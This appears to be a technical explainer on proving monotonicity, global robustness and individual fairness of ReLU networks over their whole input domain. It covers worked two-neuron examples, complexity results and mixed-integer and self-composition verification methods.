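# Guaranteeing monotonicity, robustness and individual fairness over a neural network's whole input space

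## What does it mean for a property to hold over a network's whole input space?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes until the function fits a finite set of examples. A lender might train one on past loans and then use it to score new applicants. Its accuracy on loans kept out of training gives a fair idea of how well it will do on similar applicants. Some requirements, however, allow no exceptions. If an applicant's income rises and nothing else changes, the score must not fall. A tiny change in the reported figures must not change the score much. Two applicants who differ only in race must get the same treatment. These requirements cover every applicant who could fill in the form, and almost none of those people are in the lender's data.

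Formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct, supplies tools for such requirements. However, Boetius and Leue (2023) noted in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* that neural network verifiers dealt almost exclusively with small regions around known inputs, which left inputs far from the data with no guarantee. Extending guarantees to those inputs requires first specifying exactly what must hold and for which inputs.

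### A network small enough to compute by hand

Most methods in this field apply to feedforward ReLU networks. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) explains that these networks compute layer by layer. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant (the bias) and applies the activation function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A neuron is "on" when the weighted sum plus the bias is positive and "off" otherwise.

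Katz and colleagues worked with networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLU neurons. At the other end, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list an image classifier with 138 million parameters among the test problems for that year's contest between verifiers. Two neurons are enough to show most of the ideas:

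f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with x1 and x2 each between 0 and 1.

Here x1 represents an applicant's income and x2 the applicant's age, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the output is a credit score. For x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.2, the two sums are 0.8 and 0.4. Both are positive, so the score is 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. Swapping the two values leaves the first sum at 0.8 but changes the second to −0.4, so the second neuron is off and the score is 0.8.

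The first sum is never negative on this square, so only the second neuron switches between on and off. It is on where x1 is at least x2, and the score there is (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1. Elsewhere the score is x1 + x2, so f(x1, x2) = max(2·x1, x1 + x2). Networks of realistic size don't have formulas this simple, which makes this small network useful for checking definitions.

### The general form of a property

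Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi (2025), in *SMiLE*, put a wide range of requirements into one form. Let X be the domain, meaning the set of inputs that the requirement covers, and let k be the number of inputs that it compares:

for all x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ᵏ⁾ in X: if Q(x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ᵏ⁾), then R(f(x⁽¹⁾), …, f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)).

Superscripts number whole inputs, while x1 and x2 are still the features of a single input. Q is a condition on the inputs, such as "these two applicants have the same income", and R is a condition on the outputs. A counterexample is a choice of inputs that satisfies Q but whose outputs violate R. The property holds if and only if no counterexample exists in X.

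Some properties can't be stated in terms of outputs alone. A Lipschitz bound, for example, limits the change in output to K times the change in input, so whether an output change is acceptable depends on the inputs. Boetius and Leue therefore let R refer to both inputs and outputs.

X is usually a box, which contains every combination of values that keeps each feature i between a lower limit l_i and an upper limit u_i. "The whole input space" means all of this declared box, including combinations that no data set contains and perhaps no real person has. For an image classifier, it includes pictures of pure noise.

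Properties of this form differ in how many inputs they compare and, independently, in whether they refer to particular data points. Francobaldi and colleagues call a property local if its conditions depend on the data and global if it also applies away from the data.

| | Local: tied to given data points | Global: every input in the domain |
|---|---|---|
| **One free input** | The label stays the same for every image within distance δ of one given photograph | If the sensor readings lie in stated ranges, the output lies in a stated range |
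| **Several inputs compared** | No single distortion fools the classifier on all of 100 given photographs | Of any two applicants alike except in income, the richer one never scores lower |

Ladner and colleagues describe a Collins Aerospace benchmark that includes both kinds of single-input property. Its networks estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component. Some of the properties let readings vary from a test point by between 5% and 40%. Others are "if-then" rules, which require the estimate to fall within a given range whenever the readings fall within a given range.

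Some local properties involve several inputs. One example is the absence of universal adversarial perturbations, which are single distortions that make a network misclassify many inputs. Ruling one out requires comparing the network's behaviour across a set of images, but the property is still local because those images come from the data. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) contrasts this problem with properties over the entire input space.

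Properties that compare several inputs are called relational properties, or hyperproperties. Those that compare two inputs are usually called 2-safety properties. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) treats global robustness as the representative case.

Boetius and Leue explain why global requirements so often belong to this class. A local robustness check has a reference point with a known label, so running the network once on a nearby input shows whether that input is a counterexample. Without a reference point, only a pair of inputs can be a counterexample, and comparing them means applying the same network more than once. According to Ladner and colleagues, the competition's standard specification language could not express several applications of the same network until version 2.0 came out in 2026.

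### Monotonicity, robustness and individual fairness

**Monotonicity.** *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) divides the features into a monotone group α and the rest. The network is partially monotonic in α if raising any features in α, while holding all the others fixed, never lowers the output. It is fully monotonic if α contains every feature. The worked example is fully monotonic because raising a feature never lowers 2·x1 or x1 + x2, so it never lowers the larger of the two.

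The definition of monotonicity needs the words "with all the others held fixed", but the input set that Boetius and Leue give for it omits them. Taken literally, their set would force the output to depend on the monotone feature alone. Two applicants with equal incomes would have to get the same score, however else they differed, because each would have to score at least as high as the other.

There is also a local version, which Liu and colleagues call individual monotonicity. It fixes one data point and requires that no input with lower monotone features, and the same other features, gets a higher output than that point. They show that checking one feature at a time can miss violations. On COMPAS, a data set of criminal-recidivism risk scores, they trained a network with a penalty against non-monotonic behaviour. For one person in the data, varying each of the four monotone features alone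 gave the expected response, but varying several at once revealed a violation. The single-feature checks had covered only four lines through that person's point, and the violation lay off those lines. This cannot happen if single-feature checks succeed at every point of the box, because any joint increase can be made one feature at a time, passing through other points of the box.

**Global robustness.** Katz and colleagues call a network (δ, ε)-globally robust on a region if, for every two inputs in the region within distance δ of each other, each output score changes by less than ε. If distance is the largest change in any one feature and δ = 0.1, then 2·x1 and x1 + x2 in the worked example can each change by at most 0.2. The score therefore never changes by more than 0.2, so the network is (0.1, ε)-globally robust for every ε above 0.2. Raising income from 0.6 to 0.7 at age 0.2 reaches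 this limit, since the score rises from 1.2 to 1.4.

**Individual fairness.** The narrow version requires that people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as race, sex or age, get the same decision, or scores within ε of each other. Suppose age is the protected attribute in the worked example. At income 0, the youngest applicant scores 0 and the oldest scores 1. At income 1, both score 2. The gap between youngest and oldest is 1 − x1, so the unfairness is greatest for the poorest applicants and disappears only at the top income.

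A network that never receives the protected attribute automatically satisfies the narrow version. Boetius and Leue consider this version overly simple because withholding the attribute is known not to ensure fairness in practice. Other features, such as a postcode, can act as proxies for the attribute.

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) defines the older, broader version using a similarity metric, a number d(x, y) that expresses how different two people are for the task at hand. A classifier assigns each person a probability for each outcome, and the distance between two people's probabilities must not exceed d(x, y). If two applicants are at distance 0.1, and one has a 70% chance of approval, the other's chance must lie between 60% and 80%. A metric can place two people close together even though their postcodes differ, so this version can cover stand-ins that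 the narrow one misses. What the property guarantees depends on who chooses the metric and how.

### One pattern behind all three

Each of these properties limits f(x') − f(x'') whenever the feature differences x'_i − x''_i lie within certain limits. Francobaldi and colleagues build their method on this pattern. The limits follow from the box. Both x'_i and x''_i lie between l_i and u_i, so their difference is smallest when x'_i = l_i and x''_i = u_i, which gives l_i − u_i, and largest the other way round, which gives u_i − l_i. Leaving a feature free means allowing this full range, and holding it equal means allowing only 0. (Using l_i and u_i themselves as the limits would be a mistake. With incomes from 20,000 to 100,000, it would leave out every pair of applicants whose incomes are less than 20,000 apart.)

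| Property | x'_i − x''_i, protected or monotone features | x'_i − x''_i, other features | f(x') − f(x'') |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global robustness | −δ to δ | −δ to δ | −ε to ε |
| Individual fairness, narrow version | l_i − u_i to u_i − l_i | 0 | −ε to ε |
| Monotonicity, non-decreasing | l_i − u_i to 0 | 0 | −M to 0 |

In the last row, x' is the input with the lower monotone features, so its output must not exceed the other input's. M is any number at least as large as the network's full range of outputs, so it leaves that side unlimited. Outputs in the worked example run from 0 to 2, so M = 2 is enough.

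Fairness with a similarity metric also fits, but it takes a family of such rows. Suppose the network outputs a probability of approval, and the metric d is the largest feature difference after multiplying each feature i by a weight w_i, with weight 0 for protected attributes. Then d(x', x'') is at most t exactly when every unprotected difference lies between −t/w_i and t/w_i. For each t, the output difference must lie between −t and t whenever the inputs meet these bounds.

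Wurm (2026) proved in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that deciding whether a ReLU network satisfies monotonicity or counterfactual fairness, a close relative of individual fairness, is exactly as hard as deciding whether its output stays within an interval. An existing interval checker can decide both properties without modification.

### Why a label cannot be stable everywhere

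The robustness definition above limits changes in score. For a classifier, it seems more natural to require that any two inputs within δ of each other get the same label. This is sensible around one data point, but only a constant classifier can meet the requirement over a whole connected domain.

The proof connects any two inputs a and b in the box with a straight line, which stays inside the box. We divide the line into equal steps shorter than δ. The two ends of each step must have the same label, so a and b have the same label too. Since a and b could be any two inputs, every input has the same label. In a connected domain of another shape, the path may have to bend, but a chain of short steps still joins any two points.

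Suppose the lender approves applicants whose score in the worked example is at least 1, and let δ = 0.1. The applicant at (0, 0) scores 0 and is rejected, while the one at (1, 1) scores 2 and is approved. We can go from the first to the second in eleven equal steps, each changing both features by 1/11, or about 0.09. The applicant at (5/11, 5/11) scores 10/11 and is rejected, but the next one, at (6/11, 6/11), scores 12/11 and is approved. These two applicants differ by less than δ in each feature but get different decisions, so they form a counterexample. Any other cut-off also has a counterexample, unless the lender approves everyone or no one. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2017) similarly concludes that only a constant classifier can keep every input at least some minimum distance from all differently labelled inputs.

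The argument depends on the input space being connected. A categorical feature, such as type of employment, splits the space into separate pieces with no short step between them, and different pieces may have different labels. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier fairness verifiers that relied on this separation. But the continuous features can then never change the decision within a piece, which makes no sense for a lender that looks at income.

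The argument doesn't apply to the narrow version of fairness, because changing an applicant's race leaves their income the same, so no series of such changes turns a poor applicant into a rich one. It does apply if the definition also tolerates small differences in the other features, as the general definition that Athavale and colleagues quote does. One can then alternate between two values of the protected attribute while raising the income slightly at each step, so the classifier must again be constant.

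Researchers have found three ways around the problem. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) lets the classifier abstain, so that a strip of abstentions separates approvals from rejections. Katz and colleagues limit how much the score can change but don't constrain the label. Small changes can then add up over a long walk, as they do in the eleven steps from 0 to 2, and the label can flip at the cut-off. Athavale and colleagues require agreement only where the network's confidence exceeds a threshold, so the label can change in the region of low confidence that a walk from one class to another must cross. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) takes a similar approach, measuring confidence as the gap between a class's score and the highest competing score.

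All of these are called "global robustness", and *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) found no agreed definition of the term. Two papers can therefore both report a globally robust network but have proved different properties. The notation for the distance between inputs also varies, with Katz and colleagues writing δ, and Leino and colleagues and Athavale and colleagues writing ε.

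### What counts as a proof

Verification takes a trained network and tries to find either a proof that the property holds or a counterexample. Enforcement means building, training or correcting a network so that it has the property. An enforcement method may include a verifier or use a design that makes violations impossible. It may also only discourage violations during training, which leaves it unknown whether any remain.

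A verifier can answer "true", "false" or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if the property holds whenever it answers "true", and complete if it answers "true" whenever the property holds. By that definition, a program that searches for counterexamples and answers "true" when it finds none is complete, as the paper notes, even though a "true" answer from it doesn't prove that the property holds. In practice, "complete" usually means that a verifier is also sound and, given enough time, always determines whether the property holds.

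The worked example shows how a sound method can fail to be complete. Suppose the claim is that the score never exceeds 2.5. A method that bounds the two neurons separately finds that x1 + x2 is at most 2 and x1 − x2 is at most 1, so the score is at most 3. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, so the method returns "unknown". The bound is loose because it adds two maxima that no single applicant can reach together, since the first needs age 1 and the second needs age 0. Splitting into two cases, by whether the second neuron is on or off, gives a maximum of 2 in each and proves the claim.

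VNN-COMP's scoring reflects how much worse a false proof is than no answer. Ladner and colleagues report that a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. If two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce its counterexample, because anyone can check it by running the network on it.

A full guarantee is a proof that the declared domain contains no counterexample. A low rate of violations is not such a proof, though the two are easy to confuse in testing. In the worked example, age is protected and scores may differ by at most 0.9. If we choose an income and two ages at random, the chance that the pair breaks the limit is about 1 in 1,500, so a test on 1,000 such pairs has roughly an even chance of finding no violation. Yet the scores of the youngest and oldest applicants with income 0 differ by a full point.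 Most enforcement methods that Francobaldi and colleagues surveyed bring a network closer to satisfying a property without certifying that it does.

A low violation rate is sometimes enough. *gRoMA* (2023) argues that a safety-critical system can count as robust enough if adversarial inputs are sufficiently unlikely, so it estimates their probability instead of proving a full guarantee. That seems reasonable when failures come from chance alone, but much less so when an attacker picks the inputs or the law entitles each applicant to equal treatment. The estimate also depends on an assumed distribution of inputs, as the risk measure in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) does explicitly. If a lender moves into a poorer district, the old violation rate no longer describes its applicants, but a proof over the whole box still covers every applicant whose features lie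 within its limits.

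## Why is a guarantee over the whole input space harder than one at sample points?

Checking a network at one data point means running it once. Proving a property over a small region around that point takes more work, and proving it over the whole domain takes far more. The domain is much larger than any data set, the obvious checks can miss violations, a counterexample usually consists of two inputs, and the network behaves in a more complicated way over a large region than over a small one. Complexity theory explains surprisingly little of this gap.

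### Data points leave almost all of the domain unchecked

Liu and colleagues describe each person in the COMPAS data by 13 features. If every feature could take only ten values, there would be 10^13 possible inputs. The data set holds 6,172 people, who cover at most about six in every ten billion of those inputs. Running the network on all 10^13 would take about 116 days at a million runs per second, which is slow but possible. Their loan-default data set has 28 features, and the same exercise would take about 300 trillion years.

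For continuous features, even checking the full grid is not enough, because the network can violate the property between grid points. We also need a limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose the output never changes by more than twice the largest feature change, as in the worked example, and stays at least 0.1 below the forbidden level at the centre of every grid cell. Cells of side 0.1 are then small enough, since no feature differs by more than 0.05 from its value at the nearest centre. With 13 features, that again means 10^13 cells. The limit is also hard to find. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that computing a ReLU network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even with one hidden layer.

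Random testing does no better. A violation that occupies a tenth of the range in each of ten features fills 10^-10 of the domain. A million random inputs have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting it, and it takes about seven billion to have an even chance. A search that follows the network's gradients may find the violation much sooner, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

Local verification proves the property in a small region around each data point. Suppose it succeeds for all 6,172 people with δ = 0.1, after every feature is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Each region is a 13-dimensional box with side 0.2 and volume 0.2^13, or about 8 × 10^-10. Together, the boxes cover at most about five millionths of the domain. Covering all of it would take at least 5^13 boxes, about 1.2 billion, and they would have to form a regular grid, which the data points do not.

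More data can't close this gap for a classifier. Finitely many regions, each with a single label throughout, can cover a connected domain only if they all share one label, for the same reason that only a constant classifier is stable everywhere. So some inputs near the decision boundary always stay uncovered. Even a complete cover wouldn't be enough to prove fairness. The youngest and oldest applicants differ by the whole range of a feature, so no ball of radius 0.1 contains both, and no single local proof compares their scores.

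Froese and colleagues mention the common assumption that real data lie near a surface of much lower dimension than the input space. Most of the box may therefore contain no real people, which is a good reason not to read the volumes above as failure rates. The assumption doesn't help much with a full guarantee, because nobody has described the surface exactly enough to restrict a proof to it, and an attacker has no reason to stay on it.

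### Checking one feature at a time can mislead

Liu and colleagues' COMPAS network had only two layers. It looked monotonic in every single-feature plot for one person, but it was not. Its risk score should rise with prior adult convictions, juvenile felonies, juvenile misdemeanours and other convictions. The counterexample is no higher than that person on any of these four features and has the same values on the other nine, yet it gets a higher risk score.

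A network with two neurons shows how this can happen:

g(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + 3·ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), with x1 and x2 between 0 and 1.

Plots that start from the person at (1, 1) and lower one feature at a time miss this network's monotonicity violation. Along both plotted lines, x1 + x2 stays at 1 or above, so the second neuron is off and the score is just the first neuron's output, which falls from 2 to 1 and looks monotonic. At (0, 0), the second neuron contributes 3, so the person with the lowest values on both features gets a higher score than the person with the highest.

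Plots like these are popular because they take little compute. With ten values per feature, the four curves for one person take 40 runs. Trying every combination of the four features takes 10,000 runs, and covering everybody means repeating this for each of the 10^9 settings of the other nine features.

### A counterexample is a pair of inputs

A verifier that looks for a violation of global robustness has to choose two inputs, so 13 features become 26 unknown numbers. Monotonicity and the narrow version of fairness add fewer unknowns, because the two inputs must agree on most features. Four monotone features give 17 unknowns, and one protected attribute gives 14. In every case, the verifier still has to follow two runs of the network, which doubles the number of neurons it has to track.

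Monotonicity can be checked without the second run. A ReLU network is monotonic exactly when its slope in each monotone feature is never negative, and the slope at a point depends on that point alone. Liu and colleagues use this fact, but they still consider the problem harder than checking robustness around a data point, because the slope condition has to hold over the whole domain.

For robustness, the verifier must analyze the two runs together. In the worked example with δ = 0.1, suppose we bound each run separately. Each score lies between 0 and 2, so the scores differ by at most 2. This bound is correct but useless, because it doesn't use the fact that the two inputs are close and so holds for any two applicants, however far apart.

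We can keep it by tracking the differences between the runs from layer to layer:

1. Each feature differs by at most 0.1 between the two inputs.
2. The sums x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 therefore each differ by at most 0.2.
3. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so each neuron's output also differs by at most 0.2.
4. The score adds the two neurons, so it differs by at most 0.4.

The true maximum is 0.2. The bound is still twice that because the two neurons cannot both reach their largest difference for the same pair. The first neuron's difference is largest when both features rise together, and the second's is largest when one rises as the other falls. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* refines this kind of lock-step tracking by recording how each difference depends on the inputs, so that some of these conflicting differences cancel.

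### More neurons switch inside a larger region

A ReLU neuron is *stable* on a region if it is on for every input there or off for every input, and *unstable* if it is on for some inputs and off for others. A stable neuron either passes on its sum unchanged or outputs 0. Both are linear, so a verifier can treat the neuron exactly with almost no computation. If all neurons are stable, the whole network is linear on that region.

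In the worked example, the first neuron is stable on the whole square, but the second neuron's stability depends on the region. Around the applicant at (0.6, 0.2), with δ = 0.1, x1 − x2 lies between 0.2 and 0.6, so the second neuron stays on. The score there is exactly 2·x1 and ranges from 1.0 to 1.4. Over the whole square, x1 − x2 ranges from −1 to 1, so the second neuron is unstable.

A verifier can deal with an unstable neuron by splitting the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case. It can also replace the neuron with an over-approximation, usually a band between two parallel lines. When x1 − x2 runs from −1 to 1, the neuron's output always lies between (x1 − x2)/2 and (x1 − x2)/2 + 0.5. Adding the first neuron gives a score of at most 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5, which is 2.5 at its largest, while the true maximum is 2. (*Differential Zonotopes* uses this same network as its running example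 and gets a range of 0 to 3, because its band is twice as wide as it needs to be.) On a smaller region, the band is narrower and the neuron is less likely to need one:

| δ | Share of centre points around which the second neuron is unstable | Greatest height of the band |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4% | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 36% | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 84% | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 |

With δ = 0.5, the region around the middle of the square is the whole domain. So a global check has to approximate more unstable neurons than a local one, and its approximation of each is worse. In a deep network, these errors feed into the next layer, where they widen the ranges and can make further neurons look unstable.

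Splitting avoids the error but can produce up to 2^k cases for k unstable neurons, one for each on/off pattern. A pair of runs can produce up to 4^k, since a neuron may be on in one run and off in the other. Not every pattern can occur. With two inputs, a hidden layer of 100 neurons cuts the plane along at most 100 lines, which gives at most 5,051 pieces instead of 2^100. This saving shrinks quickly as inputs are added, and with 13 inputs the same layer can produce about 8 × 10^15 pieces. For deeper networks, Froese and colleagues give a bound that grows like n^(h·d), where n is the number of neurons per layer, h the number of hidden layers and d the number of inputs. Treating a pair of inputs as one long input doubles d.

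### Local and global checks have the same worst-case complexity

Complexity theory asks how the time needed to solve a problem grows with its size in the worst case. An algorithm counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class co-NP if every "no" has a short certificate that a fast algorithm can check. (The class NP is the mirror image, with certificates for "yes".)

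Whether a ReLU network has a given property is a problem of this kind, because a violation is easy to confirm. In *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024), the certificate is the on/off state of every neuron at the counterexample, plus the output condition that fails. With the states fixed, the network is linear, so linear programming, a standard fast method for systems of linear inequalities, can confirm that such an input exists. For example, the certificate "both neurons on" can refute the false claim that the score in the worked example never exceeds 1.9. It reduces the score to 2·x1, and the conditions x1 ≥ x2 and 2·x1 > 1.9 lead to a counterexample such as (1, 0). When the property holds, nobody knows a certificate that is always this short. The obvious proof checks every possible on/off pattern.

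A problem is co-NP-complete if it belongs to co-NP and every other problem in co-NP can be translated into it quickly. A fast algorithm for one such problem would give fast algorithms for all of co-NP and NP, which would settle the P versus NP question. Almost everyone expects that no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it. Basu and Sabin (2026) still treated the question as open at the end of November 2026 in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*. The hardness results here assume that no such algorithm exists.

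Wurm (2024) proved that robustness around one given point and global robustness are both co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, with distance measured as the largest change in any feature. Wurm (2026) added counterfactual fairness, which requires the decision to stay the same when the protected attribute changes, and gave a new proof for monotonicity that turns a logic puzzle into a network.

The puzzle is a 3-CNF formula, a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Each clause names three literals, meaning variables or their negations, and at least one of the three must be true. Deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause is a classic NP-complete problem. The network is built as follows:

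1. Each variable becomes an input z, where values above 1/2 count as true. Four ReLU neurons compute a value for the variable, 2z − 1, and one for its negation, 1 − 2z, and cut both off below 0 and above 1. At most one of the two is positive.
2. For each clause, two neurons add the values of its three literals and cut the sum off at 1.
3. The next neuron adds up the m clauses. If all inputs are 0 or 1, the total is the number of satisfied clauses. An in-between input never does better than the assignment it rounds to, so the total can reach m only if the formula is satisfiable. Otherwise it is at most m − 1.
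4. A last neuron subtracts m − 1 and applies ReLU. Its output, g(z), is 0 everywhere if the formula is unsatisfiable and reaches 1 somewhere if it is satisfiable.

Wurm turns this into a question about monotonicity by adding an input t between 0 and 1 and making the final output ReLU(g(z) − t). If the formula is unsatisfiable, the output is always 0. If it is satisfiable, some z gives g(z) = 1, and raising t from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 1 to 0. So the network is monotonic in t exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. For fairness, t is the protected attribute, and a similar construction makes the decision depend on t for some z exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

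Translating a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses into a network takes only about 1,200 neurons, although the formula has 2^100 possible assignments. A fast and complete monotonicity checker would therefore be a fast solver for all such formulas.

Verifying global properties and verifying local robustness are both co-NP-complete, so this classification doesn't explain why the global problem is harder in practice. It ignores any slowdown by a fixed power, so running two copies of the network doesn't change it. It also allows any network and any region. In Wurm's 2024 hardness proof for a local version of the Lipschitz property, the "ball" has radius 1/2 around the centre of the unit cube, so it is the entire cube. Shrinking the ball and enlarging the first-layer weights to match would leave the problem just as hard. A trained network usually behaves much more simply on a small ball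 around a data point. The practical gap comes from this difference, the size of the domain and the need to compare two runs. *Differential Zonotopes* reports that local tools handled thousands of neurons at a time when tools for its kind of global robustness handled tens.

### Few inputs or noisy weights do not remove the hardness

Having few inputs makes a guarantee easier to compute, which helps with credit models, since they often have only a dozen or so features, far fewer than an image has pixels. For a fixed number of inputs and layers, going through all the linear pieces takes polynomial time, but the number of inputs appears in the exponent. Froese and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers, the exponent has to grow in proportion to the number of inputs, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that 3-CNF puzzles require exponential time. Each extra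 feature can therefore multiply the work.

Another hope is that only contrived networks are hard to verify. A network built from a logic puzzle has perfectly matched weights, which training would never produce, and a little noise might destroy the structure that makes it hard. Similarly, the simplex method for linear programming is slow on certain contrived problems but fast on average after small random changes to them.

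*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) considers networks whose weights are at most 1 in absolute value and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2^-11, about 0.0005, to every weight and bias. It shows that, even with this noise, no sound and complete verifier can have a polynomial expected running time for every original network, unless all NP problems have fast randomised algorithms. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer in which each neuron has at most three inputs.

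The proof uses formulas that are either satisfiable or have at least a tenth of their clauses fail under every assignment. Telling the two kinds apart is still NP-hard. The maximum output of Soltanalian's network is one third of the largest number of clauses that can be satisfied together. With m clauses, this maximum is m/3 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 0.9·m/3 if it isn't, so a threshold halfway between these values leaves a margin of at least m/60 on both sides. The combined effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but at this noise level the probability that it changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8).

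The margin has to grow with the network for this to work. In a comparison using networks with only one defect, the noise level at which Soltanalian's bound still protected the answer half the time fell from about 0.001 for one block to about 0.0000085 for 128 blocks. So the proof doesn't rely on borderline cases, since its networks either stay well within the limit or break it by a wide margin, and it is still hard to determine which.

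The starting networks are still worst cases, so the theorem doesn't predict how long a verifier will take on a network trained on loan data. Soltanalian notes that fast methods remain possible for networks with few unstable neurons, special architectures or margins created by training. Developers could therefore choose or train a network that is easier to verify.

### Sigmoid networks may have no complete verifier

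Everything so far depends on ReLU being made of straight pieces. Some networks use smooth functions instead, such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1, or the related tanh. These functions can't be split into a finite list of linear cases, so an on/off pattern can't serve as a certificate.

For networks whose activations include ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, it is not known whether any algorithm can always give the right answer. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, prove that verifying these networks is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always finishes with the correct answer, if and only if a problem posed by the logician Alfred Tarski in the 1950s is decidable. Tarski's problem asks for an algorithm that decides whether any given statement about the real numbers is true, where the statement can use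 addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function. Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026), in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, still had to assume Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, to show that such an algorithm exists.

Some special cases are easier. *Verisig* (2018) proves decidability for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer, under mild assumptions on the weights. The 2026 paper by Wurm shows that checking either monotonicity or counterfactual fairness for sigmoid networks in general is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has no real solution, which researchers believe is harder than anything in co-NP. According to Wurm, this is why existing monotonicity checkers either handle only piecewise linear networks or give up completeness.

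Giving up completeness is often acceptable. A verifier can enclose the sigmoid curve between straight lines and still produce sound proofs, though it may sometimes have to return "unknown". Allowing a small error also helps. Isac and colleagues point out that deciding whether an output can reach a given level becomes NP-complete once the answer may be off by a fixed tolerance. A lender who needs scores to stay within 0.1 of each other could then try to prove a slightly stricter limit, such as 0.099, to leave room for the error.

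## How can a global property be proved for a network that is already trained?

A proof for a trained network usually starts with two copies of the network that have the same weights but separate inputs, x' and x''. These inputs must satisfy the property's input condition, such as lying within δ of each other. A solver then searches for the largest value of f(x') − f(x''). The property holds over the whole domain if this maximum is within the allowed limit; otherwise, the two inputs that produce it are a counterexample. Researchers in program verification call this construction self-composition, and Athavale and colleagues call the combined network a product network.

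Proving a different property mostly requires changing the limits on the differences between the inputs. For monotonicity, x' is the input with the lower monotone features, and any positive maximum is a violation.

### Writing the two copies as a mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer program (MIP) asks for the largest value of a linear expression under linear constraints, where some of the variables must be whole numbers. A neuron's weighted sum is already linear. Its ReLU needs one extra variable, a, which must be 0 or 1 and records whether the neuron is on. Let s be the weighted sum plus the bias, and suppose s always lies between a negative number L and a positive number U. The neuron's output z then satisfies four constraints:

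- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ s
- z ≤ U·a
- z ≤ s − L·(1 − a)

If a = 1, the last constraint becomes z ≤ s, which together with z ≥ s forces z = s. If a = 0, the third becomes z ≤ 0, so z = 0 and s cannot be positive. The constraints therefore describe ReLU exactly. A stable neuron does not need the variable a.

In the worked example, only the second neuron is unstable, with L = −1 and U = 1, so the two-copy problem has two 0-or-1 variables, one for each copy.

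A MIP solver starts by letting each a take any value between 0 and 1. This makes the problem easy to solve but allows an unstable neuron's output to be as high as U·(s − L)/(U − L). With δ = 0.1, the scores in the worked example can then differ by 0.7. The applicants (0.6, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.5) produce this difference. The second neuron actually outputs 0 for both, but the loosened constraints let it output 0.5 for the first, which gives scores of 1.7 and 1.0.

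The solver next splits the problem into one case where a is 0 in the first copy and another where it is 1. The bound drops to 0.2 in both cases. Real applicants reach this difference, so the search ends. Alternating between bounding and splitting in this way is called branch and bound.

The method is complete, because after enough splits no neuron is left to approximate, but it is too slow for all but small networks. Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022) reported in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* that exact methods could not certify networks with more than 64 neurons within a day.

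A MIP solver that runs out of time still returns two numbers: the largest difference it found between real inputs, and a proven upper limit on the difference. If the allowed difference ε is at least the upper limit, the property holds. If ε is below the difference already found, the property fails. Otherwise, the answer is "unknown".

### Reusing verifiers made for a single input

Most neural network verifiers take one network, a box of inputs and a condition on the output. Boetius and Leue fit relational properties into this format by adding two small auxiliary networks. A generator turns each point of a box into the inputs to be compared. A checker takes those inputs and the trained network's outputs for them, and computes a number that is non-negative exactly when the inputs and outputs satisfy the property. The designer sets the weights of both auxiliary networks by hand instead of training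 them, so that they express the conditions exactly.

For global robustness, the construction works as follows:

1. The box contains every input x in the domain, combined with every shift t whose entries lie between −δ and δ.
2. The generator outputs x and x + t, and clips x + t wherever it leaves the domain.
3. Two copies of the trained network compute the scores of these two inputs.
4. The checker outputs ε minus the absolute difference between the scores.

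Global robustness, with a difference of exactly ε allowed, holds exactly when the last number is never negative on the box. This is an ordinary single-input property of one larger network. A ReLU network can compute clipping and absolute values because max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b, and minimums and absolute values can be written using maximums.

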